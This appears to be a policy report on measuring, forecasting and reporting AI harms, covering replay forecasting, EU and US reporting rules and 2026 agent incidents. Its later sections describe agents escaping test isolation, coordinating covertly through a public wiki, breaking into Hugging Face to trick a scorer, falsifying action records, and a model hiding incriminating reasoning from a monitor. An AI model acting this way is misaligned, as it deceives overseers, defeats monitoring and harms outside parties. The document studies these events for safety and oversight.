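Cars are an exception to the common view that risk grows with each step away from human control. Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers do. IIHS warns that partial automation, which requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over, creates its own risks because supervision is monotonous and many drivers trust the system too much. In cars, partial automation may therefore be more dangerous than full automation. This does not carry over to software agents, which have no equivalent of a well-mapped city and may face tasks that nobody has tried before.

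Stein and colleagues argue that new tools extend what a model can do in unpredictable ways. This is a good reason to expect more harm, but it doesn't show how much more. A pharmacy, for example, could estimate the effect by connecting its AI system to prescription records for a random half of its customers and comparing harm in the two groups. Access might increase or reduce harm, since correct records would also prevent some wrong doses.

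User group clearly matters, but it can matter in two ways that call for different responses. Babies may have more poisonings because any dosing error is more dangerous for them, whichever chatbot their parents use, or because this particular chatbot makes more errors about babies. In the table at the start of this section, babies did worse than other groups with both chatbots, which suggests that their greater vulnerability is a cause. The rival's chatbot also did worse than the pharmacy's for every group, which suggests a problem with the rival's chatbot. The hospital algorithm was a clear case of a system that served one group worse.

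It is difficult to draw general conclusions about chatbots because few are widely used, and a handful of companies make most of the models that people use. Five yes-or-no properties can occur in 32 combinations, and separating their effects takes at least six systems with a suitable mix of properties, even if the effects simply add up. The properties also tend to occur together. If every chatbot with memory also has tools, investigators cannot tell which of the two is responsible for a harm, however much data they collect about those chatbots.

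Updates have the same problem on a smaller scale, as with GPT-4o, because companies save up changes and release them together. Different chatbots also attract different users. People who want companionship choose a chatbot with a warm manner, people who write software choose one that is good at code, and someone who becomes unwell may switch from one to another. Differences in injury rates between chatbots therefore partly reflect differences between their users, and companies rarely know enough about those users to compare similar groups.

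Experiments within one company avoid most of this, because the company assigns users at random and changes only one property. Each result applies only to that company's system, but several companies could run the same experiment. If four of them each switched memory off for a random 1% of users for three months and counted the same outcomes in the same way, the results would show whether memory affects those outcomes in general or only in one product.

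## How monitoring data support forecasts

The pharmacy might want to know how many poisonings to expect next month, whether the next version of its chatbot will give more wrong doses than this one, or whether the chatbot will start to cause a kind of harm that nobody has recorded. Past counts are a fair guide to next month's poisonings, and developers have begun to test new versions on old conversations. Monitoring data are much less useful for predicting harms that nobody has recorded.

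### Projecting a known harm

If the pharmacy has 500,000 conversations in May, April's rate (12 poisonings in 300,000) would lead to 20 poisonings. That number is uncertain because April may have been an unusually good or bad month, and because May will have luck of its own. If past use produced *x* cases and future use will be *r* times as large, the forecast is *rx*, and its standard error is about

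√(*rx* + *r*²*x*)

The first term comes from chance variation in May and the second from not knowing the true rate. Here *r* is 5/3, so the standard error is √(20 + 33), or 7.3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives the pharmacy a forecast of 6 to 34 poisonings.

Forecasting over a longer period does not make the forecast much more precise. For a year with six million conversations, *r* is 20, the forecast is 240 and the interval runs from about 100 to 380. Good and bad months mostly cancel out over a year, but any error in the estimated rate remains, and only more past cases can reduce it. The pharmacy could add data from March, when it had 8 poisonings in 400,000 conversations. That would lower the forecast for May to 14, but if an update in April caused the rise, the March figures come from a different version of the chatbot.

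The interval also assumes that the same kinds of people will ask the same kinds of questions. In April, conversations about babies led to 10 poisonings per 100,000 and all others to 1 per 100,000. The total for May could therefore be the same 500,000 conversations with very different results:

| What happens in May | Conversations about babies | Other conversations | Expected poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|
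| A third are still about babies | 167,000 | 333,000 | 20 |
| All the growth comes from other questions | 100,000 | 400,000 | 14 |
| Half are about babies | 250,000 | 250,000 | 28 |
| Half are about babies, and a new safeguard prevents 80% of their poisonings | 250,000 | 250,000 | 8 |

The 80% in the last row is the hardest number to estimate. The pharmacy can test how many wrong doses the safeguard catches, but parents who know the app checks doses may stop reading the label, so poisonings might fall by less than wrong answers do.

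### Answers too rare to appear in a test

A projection like this needs some cases to start from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast bad answers that have not occurred yet. A single answer is either bad or not, but the probability of a bad answer is a number that researchers can measure while it is still tiny. The method works like this:

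1. Sample some questions, say 1,000, from the kind that users will ask.
2. For each question, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability*. The direct way to get it is to ask the same question many times and count.
3. Keep the ten highest probabilities, because a few questions usually account for most of the risk.
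4. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use, and convert back to a probability.

Suppose the worst question in 100 leads the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend an overdose once in a million answers (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many questions, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. Extending the straight line assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining value. The worst question in 10,000 would then produce an overdose recommendation about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. None of the 1,000 tested questions was nearly that bad. The assumption comes from extreme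 value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory predicts a straight line for many kinds of data, though not all.

The probabilities also give the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* questions, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance can be high even if each question is very unlikely to get a bad answer. With 100,000 questions that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

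To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the worse error for safety, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the ten highest.

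The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method therefore usually gives good forecasts, but a developer cannot tell in advance which ones will be too far off to be useful.

Most of these tests also used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test that used real sampled answers was more accurate, with errors of about a factor of 1.5.

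Every test drew its small and large samples from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the mix of questions, and they note that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. They suggest applying the method to live use, where a developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. Fresh questions would keep the sample closer to what users are asking now.

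Asking each question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful answers, collect those answers, and weight each by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If half the altered copy's answers are harmful and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's risk of giving a harmful answer is about 1 in 200,000. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate this risk.

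### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI predicts how a new version of a model will behave by giving it real conversations that users had with the old one. OpenAI staff described an early form of this method in December 2025. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

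They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations to find the actual rate, at least as measured by those checks.

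For GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2 in March 2026, some of the forecasts and results per 100,000 replies were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
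| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, but it missed a 2.5-fold rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance. Its forecast was also too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error across the company's forecasts for several models was a factor of 1.5.

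One weakness is that the earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model. Suppose the pharmacy's old chatbot always asks for the baby's weight, and the new one never does. In a replay, the weight is often already in the conversation because the old chatbot asked for it, so the new one gives a correct dose. After release, the new chatbot doesn't ask for the weight and gives wrong doses.

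Williams and colleagues measured the effect of using old conversations by replaying GPT-5.4, once it was in use, on both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed replies with its real ones in its own conversations to measure how unrealistic the simulation was. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that they generated the replayed replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and say they have since fixed this.

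So the old replies distorted the forecasts less than one might expect, at least between two similar models. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold after a big change in what a model can do. They also found that bad behaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than it did when a new model was introduced, so replaying only the most recent conversations is probably better.

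Replays have an advantage over ordinary tests, which models can often recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but nearly all of those from standard tests.

Agents are harder to replay because rerunning their work with live tools could do damage, such as deleting a database. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code and records of past responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used these simulations to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when staff began using the model.

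OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts about 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor that raises these flags relies on the model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the predicted fall may therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see.

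Researchers outside OpenAI cannot access its conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection of donated logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations and checked the results against OpenAI's private data. Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the forecasts were within roughly a factor of 11 of the true rates. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents as for the others, which is unsurprising because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

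All these forecasts concern what a model will write or do. Forecasting injuries also requires estimating how often the model's mistakes cause harm. Suppose one answer in 2,000 from the pharmacy's chatbot gives too high a dose, and one conversation in 25,000 ends in a poisoning. If a replay predicts half as many wrong doses from the new version, poisonings will halve only if the remaining mistakes are no more dangerous than the old ones. If the overdoses are larger, the new version could poison more babies even though it makes fewer mistakes.

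### Forecasting from incident counts and insurance claims

Forecasts for a whole industry usually have to start from public incident collections, where entries can multiply because use or news coverage has grown. Suppose entries about chatbots rise from 100 to 300 in a year, while use doubles and the share of harms that reach the collection grows by 50%. Those two changes explain the whole increase (2 × 1.5 = 3), so twice as many people were harmed and each use was as safe as before. Extending the tripling for three more years would give a forecast of 27 times as many entries, but if use kept doubling and nothing else changed, harm would increase eightfold.

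Insurance claims could be a better starting point because an insurer knows how many customers it covers and usually looks into a claim before paying it. If an insurer covers 2,000 pharmacies with chatbots for a year and pays six claims over wrong doses, it has a rate of 3 per 1,000 pharmacies. Six claims are not many, so an actuary would blend this rate with that of a larger, similar group. The weight on the insurer's own figure is

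*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of pharmacies and *k* is larger when the groups an insurer covers tend to have similar rates. If pharmacies without chatbots have 1 claim per 1,000 and *k* is 6,000, *Z* is 0.25 and the forecast is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 per 1,000. This is a sensible way to set a price, but it assumes that pharmacies with chatbots are much like the rest, which is what a safety investigator wants to find out.

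Insurance claims also leave out harms that a policy excludes, losses too small to claim for, and injuries for which nobody is liable. Serious cases can take years to settle, and the claim form may have no question about whether AI was involved. Claims can rise without any more injuries, for example after a court ruling that makes it easier to sue, though the insurer's figure would still be right as a forecast of payments.

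### Harms that nobody has seen before

Analysts can use past incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a method that divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a collection has 200 incidents and 14 kinds that have occurred only once, the chance is about 7%. The estimate depends heavily on how finely one divides incidents into kinds, and it does not show what the new kind will be or how many people it will hurt.

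Forecasting from past incidents assumes that future incidents will come from the same sources, which fails when systems gain new abilities. For example, ten years of records about chatbots that could only talk would contain no cases of a chatbot emptying someone's bank account, but that would be no evidence about how likely the first chatbot with access to bank accounts is to do so.

Replaying conversations can reveal new behaviour as well as measure known kinds. OpenAI has a model search the replayed conversations for misbehaviour that is not on its list. Williams and colleagues report that this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. They already knew about calculator hacking by then, and it was fairly common, so this one success does not show how well the search finds other misbehaviour.

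For GPT-5.4, the researchers set out in advance what they would conclude if their search found nothing new. They assumed that the search would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 samples. The search found nothing new, so they concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour had a rate as high as 0.003%. The weak point is the assumption that the search never overlooks a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

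OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, such a behaviour could still occur up to 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations.

A replay also covers only the settings it draws on. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had searched simulated ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour. The same month, OpenAI agents working on difficult hacking problems in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two are consistent, because the agents were not answering ChatGPT users, but they show that a clean result for one use of a model is weak evidence about another. The case for acting on harms that would be catastrophic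 the first time has to rest on something other than past rates.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

Forecasters can later measure the error in a number they published if the forecast states the amount of use, the period and the counting method. If they publish ranges, they can also check whether the ranges are wide enough. About 95 out of a hundred 95% intervals should contain the true value, and if only 70 do, the intervals are too narrow. Jones and colleagues say their method still needs uncertainty estimates, and Williams and colleagues registered a single predicted rate for each behaviour.

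To compare two forecasts of a rate, Williams and colleagues used a score that measures how surprising the result would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast *p* and *K* cases in *N* replies, it is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Lower scores are better, and forecasters score best on average by giving the rate they believe. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. The replay's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 scores 386, and a forecast that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 11 scores 330. A perfect forecast would have scored 314.

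The replay scored better than the assumption that nothing would change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the replay scored better on 8 of these. OpenAI emphasises this second result because large changes matter most for safety. However, nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much, so a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot limit its use of the forecasts to those behaviours.

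The average also depends heavily on common behaviours. The replay did badly on made-up facts, and would have beaten the assumption of no change if they had been left out. Its failure to predict the rise in emotional reliance affected the average only about 3% as much, because such replies are a tenth as common as made-up facts. Anyone scoring forecasts of harm should give more weight to behaviours that can injure people, and should choose the weights before seeing the results.

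Forecasters can easily improve a forecast after the event, sometimes without meaning to. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They replaced these forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better. They corrected the error and published the scores from all three stages, so readers can see how much each change affected the scores.

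OpenAI published forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the real rates, as it acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 document. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible. One way would be to keep the old checking software and run it once more after each release, even if a better version exists by then.

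Even careful scoring leaves out some of the most important forecasts. If a developer uses a replay to forecast that a new model will do serious harm, and so never releases it, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. If the developer instead adds a safeguard and releases the model, a low rate of harm may mean that the safeguard worked or that the forecast was too high. The developer can partly distinguish these explanations by replaying the same conversations with and without the safeguard and publishing both forecasts before the release.

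## How incidents are reported and investigated

Every rate and forecast of harm depends on someone noticing harm and reporting it. For AI systems, the law increasingly specifies who must report to whom, and how quickly, but it does much less to ensure that anyone notices the harm.

### One report, from discovery to correction

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, and the system ranks a man's heart attack as non-urgent. The ambulance arrives late and he dies. The paramedics know they were late but never saw the ranking, and the dispatcher who saw it may not learn that the man died. The error is discovered only if somebody connects the ranking with the death, for example in a routine review of deaths.

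The EU's AI Act classes systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk. Its rule on serious incidents with such systems is Article 73, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under the Act, the case would go like this:

1. The ambulance service tells the company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider.
2. The provider reports the death to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause. It has at most 10 days from when it or the ambulance service became aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.
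3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It has to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the cause.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and immediately notifies the European Commission.

If the ambulance service realises on 3 March what happened, the authority should have the report by 13 March and act by 20 March. But the countdown starts only when the service realises this, so there is no deadline if nobody connects the ranking with the death.

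The restriction in step 3 exists because a quick repair can destroy evidence. A rollback protects the next caller, but if the provider overwrites the faulty version, nobody can rerun the same call on it. Keeping a copy of the faulty version prevents this with very little effort.

The provider investigates its own product, which is a weakness, though it also knows the product best. Another weakness is that Article 73 requires incidents to be reported to the authorities but includes no step for sharing the lessons with other companies whose systems may have the same fault. This matters because, as Stein and colleagues point out, incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

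The pharmacy's poisonings would probably be reported to the medical device regulators, who handle injuries under older rules. Software that advises on treatment can count as a medical device, and for AI in medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The company therefore doesn't have to report the same poisoning twice, but anyone who wants a complete picture of harm from AI will have to search the device regulators' files too.

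### Learning and accountability

Stein and colleagues advise governments to decide what a reporting system is for, usually learning or accountability. The two purposes require different rules, because people who expect punishment will report as little as possible, but a regulator that promises never to punish anyone cannot do much about a reckless company.

Aviation has separate systems for reporting mistakes, investigating accidents and punishing violations. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days and it involved no crime or accident. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board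 (NTSB) investigates. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it leaves punishment to the regulator and the courts. The law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Stein and colleagues cite evidence that transport safety boards, which investigate accidents, have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that somebody must also have the money and authority to act on a board's findings.

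The AI rules mostly combine the two purposes. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73. The company is supposed to report frankly to an authority that can penalise it.

Companies can leave important facts out of their incident reports, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator described the collision but left out the dragging, and the regulator later fined the company $1.5 million. The fine gives other companies a reason to report fully, but it was possible only because there was video of the crash.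 An incomplete report about a conversation that the company has since deleted would be much harder to expose.

### The duties compared

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. For listed uses such as hiring, policing and emergency calls, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a chapter the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and probably no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

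Systems already on the market before those dates remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service that bought its call-ranking system in 2026 might therefore have no duty under Article 73 for almost four years. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance for companies on Article 73 by August 2025, but it had published only a draft when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, after the July change.

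Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, have a separate reporting duty. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The specific deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply.

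| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems; in practice from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | No duty to publish |
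| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk; in force) | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
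| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Modelled on California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| US crash reporting for automated vehicles (in force) | Crash with the automation on or recently on | 5 days for serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag; monthly for many minor ones | Federal road safety regulator | Individual reports public, with some details withheld |
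| FDA device reports (in force) | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days for makers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA; hospitals report injuries to the maker | Individual reports public, without names |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office directly supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines.

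A rule in the table with a longer deadline can be stricter if it covers more incidents. New York allows 72 hours and the FDA allows 30 days, but the FDA's rule also covers malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a scanner's software swaps two patients' images and a radiologist notices in time, the maker may still have to report it. Most of the AI rules apply only after serious harm, so they exclude most near misses.

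The other large difference is in what the systems make public. The two older systems, for cars and devices, publish individual reports, and the comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers depended on these reports. California will publish only a yearly summary, so researchers will not be able to do the same there, because a summary is too coarse to connect a harm with a model or a version.

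### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies' AI agents got into or misused other people's computer systems. The incidents below happened during testing, training or other internal use, not while customers were using a released product. They are a good test of the reporting rules because they affected other parties and the companies had detailed records.

| What happened | When | Who found it | Public by | Formal report to the AI Office |
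|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 30 July | Gave documents voluntarily |
| OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a software registry, and allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw | May | Outside researchers | 11 September | No |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | 11 May to 2 July | Four outside researchers | 7 September | Probably not |
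| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July | Yes |

The Hugging Face incident became public within days because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and announced it. The other incidents took months to become public. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on the wiki. The wiki's pages were open to anyone, but the activity became widely known only two months after it ended.

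Anthropic found its three cases by checking more than 140,000 old test runs, apparently prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The tests were supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. If each case involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of missing all three. The company therefore needed to search every run, but it had a reason to do so only after someone else's incident. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the months of delay came before the deadline could start running.

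Accounts differ on which incidents OpenAI reported. ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report, and links that report to the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but neither the wiki nor RubyGems. Euractiv's version is probably right, because it is more specific and Regnier's quoted words do not mention the wiki. OpenAI has said that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit a flaw.

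Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. If OpenAI did apply a severity test, it was the only one that could, because the Commission cannot assess an incident it does not know about. Regnier also declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. If the five days started when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, they would have ended on 25 July.

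It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that many lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. But a Commission official says the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

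The official's reading makes more sense as policy. The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without regulatory burden as long as the experiments stay in the laboratory, and these experiments did not. But a court has to interpret the text as written, and a company could plausibly win.

The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The first requests under the new powers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had broken the law.

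California's SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack no better. Under that law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The only other rule that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified some records of their actions, but as far as investigators could tell, the false records were aimed at an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A company could decide in good faith that it did not have to report this, though a cautious one would report it anyway.

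OpenAI announced in September that it was introducing an internal framework to report misaligned behaviour faster. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) describes a plan for standards on when and how to report such incidents, which OpenAI hopes other developers will also use. That would be useful, especially if the standards include near misses, but a company that sets its own threshold for reporting can also change it.

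### What independent investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They published their findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

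The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 unredacted records of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up. Most of the records were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. Outsiders rarely see a model's unedited reasoning, and this access allowed the researchers to study why the agents acted as they did. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

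About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills in which an estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved within the rules. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which is how they found each other.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A common alternative explanation, which Hardwareluxx still gave in October, is that they were looking for the answers to the test. The two explanations call for different precautions. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI should guard the answers better. If they wanted to trick the scorer to pass impossible tasks, removing those tasks would take away much of the reason for cheating, though it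 would not stop agents from cheating on tasks that are merely hard.

The researchers also found that about 7% of the agents' records contained falsified entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful falsification would be harder to notice, so they could not rule out having missed some. Anyone who monitors agents through records that the agents have access to faces the same problem.

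Some of the report's limits came from the amount of material. Many of the records were millions of words long, so the researchers had AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

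Other limits came from the agreement with OpenAI:

- OpenAI set the period to investigate, which ended on 13 July. The agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date, and this was out of scope.
- The researchers answered seven agreed questions. None covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.
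- They could not run the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents involved.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the agreement. The researchers state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text, which included details of how the unreleased model was trained.

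OpenAI seems to have been generous within these terms. It had planned for the researchers to spend two days on site, and it invited them back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete. They started with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they did not get a much fuller set until the third visit. They revised the report substantially after each return. The original two-day visit would therefore have produced a much weaker account, and nobody outside OpenAI could have insisted on a longer investigation.

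Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the report was also posted, criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's after severe incidents, and wanted the law to require it if companies do not grant it voluntarily. Both views are reasonable. The report contains much that the public would not otherwise know, and its authors were open about its limits. But a company with more to hide could have refused access, and the questions left out include those that matter most for preventing another attack.

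According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller investigation would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's countermeasures dealt with the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests shorter investigations first to establish the basic facts.

The EU now has some of the powers that such an investigation would need. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can question staff, copy records, order a company to preserve data and appoint independent experts. But it can enter business premises only within the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States. These powers also exist to establish whether a company broke the law rather than why its agents misbehaved, which gives staff good reason to say as little as possible.

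### The case for a central system

Proposals for AI incident reporting often borrow the term *adverse event* from medicine, where it means any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, calls for a system in which developers and the companies that use their models report failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Gailmard and colleagues warn that governments could handle AI as they handled social media, when they required no systematic reporting of harms and were slow to see problems such as damage to mental health.

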